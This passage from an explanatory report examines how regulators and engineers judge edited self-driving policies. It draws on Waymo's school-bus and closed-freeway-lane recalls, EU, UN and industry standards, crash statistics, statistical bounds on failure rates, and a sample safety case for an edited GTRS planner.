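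The remedy may have been incomplete. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a remedy worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the update. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

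The update did not necessarily fail just because most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, so the later period may have been longer. The update may also have completely removed one cause while cars continued to pass school buses for another reason. In the later incident that led to NHTSA's first investigation, a car came out of a side street and turned around the front of the bus, which doesn't sound like a car that stopped and then moved to get out of the way.

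### Closed freeway lanes

The second case involved two rounds of changes within a year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cover the second:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars in Phoenix drive past closure signs into freeway construction zones six times |
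| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software and starts to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more cases of cars in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Another update, meant to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter closed lanes |
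| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, with no final remedy |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. After California's order it stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

Waymo said that in the May incidents the system gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, didn't recognise the construction zone, or both. Fixing the first fault requires changing how the system ranks dangers, and fixing the second requires better detection. The June update was meant to improve both and to make cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The public report doesn't show how many of the seven cars had each fault, so an outsider can't tell whether the update gave each fault the right amount of attention.

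Keeping the cars off freeways is crude but easy to verify, because a car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. Lifting the restriction requires more evidence. California's Department of Motor Vehicles will keep it until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department had already seen one set of corrections after the May incidents.

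Waymo filed another recall the same day, about intersections where a person directs traffic. A car had followed an officer's directions and then collided after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the update for this problem on 6 November, before filing the recall.

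### What investigators ask about a system's decisions

NHTSA can demand much more than a recall report contains. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter about the school buses, investigators asked Waymo for every related test and simulation, including those still planned. They also asked for a list of relevant design changes since March 2020, with the reason for each change and the versions before and after it, and for any changes expected in the next 120 days. A company that fails to answer can be fined up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

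The letter also asked Waymo to explain briefly the decisions behind each incident. If video did not make a car's behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo was to add views of whatever in the car's perception or planning had influenced the decision.

This is close to a legal demand for interpretability, but it is about quantities such as the path the car planned and the paths it expected others to take, which an engineer can supply without knowing what any activation means. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering might not produce such predictions, and its makers would find the question harder to answer. A company that had switched off three features because its scores went up, as in the GTRS driving planner, would also find it harder, since it couldn't explain what the features had done.

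### European and UN rules

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, which includes understanding its limitations and overriding or stopping it.

Neither article requires anyone to explain the network's weights. A hospital could probably satisfy both with a dosing agent whose documentation describes its known errors and whose screen shows the uncertainty of its recommendations, even if nobody knows how the network produces them. For products such as medical devices, the Act does let the independent body that assesses the system request the trained model and its parameters, but only if every other reasonable way of checking the system has failed.

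The Act originally applied these duties to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that to August 2028. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that its provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

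These duties do not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicles under the EU's existing approval laws, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

Many of the technical rules for vehicles in Europe come from the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. Regulation No. 156, on software updates, matters more for editing. It requires a manufacturer to have an audited process for tracking which software each vehicle has and for judging, before each update, whether the update affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority. Even an edit to a single weight in an approved driving system would have to go through this process.

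In January 2026, a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving. It centers on a safety case and includes an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, track and road tests, and monitoring after release. The United States does not use the UN's approval system, so Regulation No. 156 does not cover Waymo's American cars.

### What the industry standards ask for

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists what developers should include in a safety case, and an independent assessor checks whether the case covers the topics in the standard. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and requires no particular technology. Developers following it also define "safety performance indicators", measurements taken in service that would show if a claim in the safety case is false. For the freeway fault, one indicator might be the number of closed lanes entered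 per million freeway miles.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it work out what the AI component must do for the whole vehicle to be safe, then connect those requirements to the training data, tests and monitoring. The result is an assurance argument that forms part of the vehicle's safety case.

Neither document requires an assessor to have access to a model's weights or activations. Developers can use interpretability results as evidence, but they can also build a case from requirements, tests and monitoring. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

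Under all these rules, a company can usually sell an edited policy without an outsider examining the policy's internals. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much can be learned from results alone.

### The case for judging by results

Waymo has analysed more than 270 million miles of driving without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

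An independent study had similar results. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American research institute funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, based on roughly 50 million miles. According to Streetsblog NYC (2026), the study found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

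This is a powerful argument for relying on outcomes. The record includes every kind of mistake that ends in a crash, even kinds nobody thought to test for, and it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a feature. There would also probably have been hundreds more crashes with injuries if a regulator had kept Waymo off the road until somebody could explain its networks, and people had driven those miles instead.

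The record has gaps, though. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes, for reasons such as duplication. Waymo is the only large robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can make the same comparison for its competitors. Waymo's earlier version of the analysis compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so it is poor evidence about freeways.

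More fundamentally, crash statistics miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused a crash. The early starts at school buses that led to the 2025 recall and the autumn incidents in closed lanes involved no collisions, so the crash totals don't include them. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a fault that could kill a road worker.

### How many miles without a failure are enough

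Crashes that kill people are rare enough that even a perfect record can prove little. Suppose that each trial has the same probability p of failure, independently of the others. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If an edited agent completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/n. For 3,000 trials, that limit is about one in 1,000. A single failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

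In the United States, roughly 1.2 people die in road crashes per 100 million miles driven. A driving system would need to drive 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than that. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo gave in an earlier update, this would take more than a year. The release that caused the school bus fault was replaced after 11 weeks. A large record like Waymo's therefore combines many versions, and no single version is likely to stay in use long enough to meet this test.

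Less serious crashes are more informative. At the rate implied by Waymo's figures, the fleet would have about 11 crashes with injuries in four weeks. An update that doubled the rate would lead to about 22, which would usually be noticeable. But a side effect that occurred only around school buses or closed lanes could be very dangerous there without noticeably changing the total.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but trips by cars with identical software are not. Seven such cars drove into lanes under construction on the same day in May. If one car misreads a row of cones, the next probably will too. Similarly, a thousand trips past the same correctly handled junction are much less informative than one trip past each of a thousand junctions. When trials are dependent, the true limit is higher than 3/n, sometimes much higher.

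### Carrying old miles over to a new version

If every edit reset the count to zero, a company could never use its record to support an edited policy. It can keep some of the record if it can show how often the new version behaves differently from the old one and how much harm the differences could do. Let δ be the probability per mile that the two versions make a different choice, and h the probability that such a difference leads to a failure. Then

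p_new ≤ p_old + δh

Wherever the versions make the same choices, the new one fails only if the old one would have.

Suppose the old version of a driving agent drove 250 million miles with no failures of a certain kind, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 1.2 per 100 million miles. An engineer's edit then changes the car's choice once in every million miles. If nothing is known about these changes, each one could end in a failure. The limit for the new version is then about 101 per 100 million miles, more than 80 times as high, so the old record loses nearly all its value.

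Suppose the engineer also runs 3,000 simulations of situations where the versions differ, and none ends in a failure. The same formula gives an h of at most about 0.001. The changed choices then add only 0.1 per 100 million miles, for a total of 1.3, so most of the old record still counts. Both 95% limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, assuming that the simulator is realistic and its trials are independent.

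Engineers can estimate δ without driving by running the new version on the old version's recordings. The recordings are reliable as long as the new version makes exactly the same choices as the old one, because each recorded scene is then the one it would have met. After the first difference, the recorded car no longer follows the new planner's path, which is why such open-loop tests are usually weak. The test can continue from that point in a simulator.

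The new version's choices have to match the old version's exactly. If the comparison ignores differences of a few centimetres, the new version could drift slowly out of its lane without any single step counting as a change. Comparing the two versions on recordings also can't detect a difference in a situation the old version never encountered, such as a new type of road sign.

In the case of the school bus fault, a replay comparing the August release with the previous one could have flagged cars that used to wait for a bus and now moved, if the recordings included enough stopped school buses. The replay would probably have shown many other changes too, because a new way of predicting other road users affects driving everywhere. Engineers can examine every difference by hand only if there are few of them, which gives small edits an advantage over large updates.

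### A short safety case for an edited planner

The suspected fault in GTRS, whose "car ahead" feature influenced its traffic-light score, can serve as an example. Imagine that engineers remove this influence by changing only the activations that go into that score:

x_light = x − zᵢdᵢ

x_other = x

Here x is the original activations, zᵢ is the strength of the "car ahead" feature, and dᵢ is its activation pattern. All the other scores are still calculated from x.

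The engineers' main claim is that version 2 of the planner is acceptably safe to carry passengers without a driver on the surface streets of one named city, by day and in dry weather. They might support it like this:

| Claim | Basis | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version 1 could treat the absence of a car ahead as a sign that there was no red light | Inspection, then testing with red lights and no cars | People may have misunderstood the feature |
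| 2. The pattern removed from version 2 no longer contributes to the activations used for the traffic-light score | Proof from the edited formula | Other features may carry the same information |
| 3. Version 2 stops at red lights whether or not there is a car ahead | Testing in a simulator and on a closed track | Real lights may be harder to see |
| 4. All other scores are the same as before for any given input | Proof from the edited formula | The chosen path can still change |
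| 5. The car's choice changes no more than once per million miles | Testing on version 1's recordings | The recordings may lack rare situations |
| 6. The car never crosses a stop line at a red light it has detected | Proof about a shield outside the planner | The detector may miss the light, or the brakes may be weaker than assumed |
| 7. Engineers will notice an increase in violations and return to version 1 | Monitoring | Some violations may go unreported |

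Only the first claim depends on inspection, and it still needs a test to confirm it. If that claim were false, the edit would have been unnecessary, but the evidence for the other claims would still be valid. Inspection is useful here mainly because it led the engineers to a narrow edit. If they had retrained the whole planner, claim 4 would be false and the car's choices would probably change far more often than once per million miles.

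The proofs of claims 2 and 4 are simple but possible only because GTRS calculates its scores separately. A typical reinforcement learning policy has no separate scores, so an edit to it could affect every decision. Unless the network were small enough for an equivalence proof, the engineers would have to rely entirely on tests.

The safety case also has to define "acceptably safe". Suppose the company requires fewer than one red-light violation per million miles. To show this from driving alone, its cars would need to drive about 3 million miles without a violation. If the company installs version 2 on 5% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, those cars cover 200,000 miles a week and need 15 weeks to reach that distance. The whole fleet could cover it in less than a week, but if the edit were faulty, every car would have the fault.
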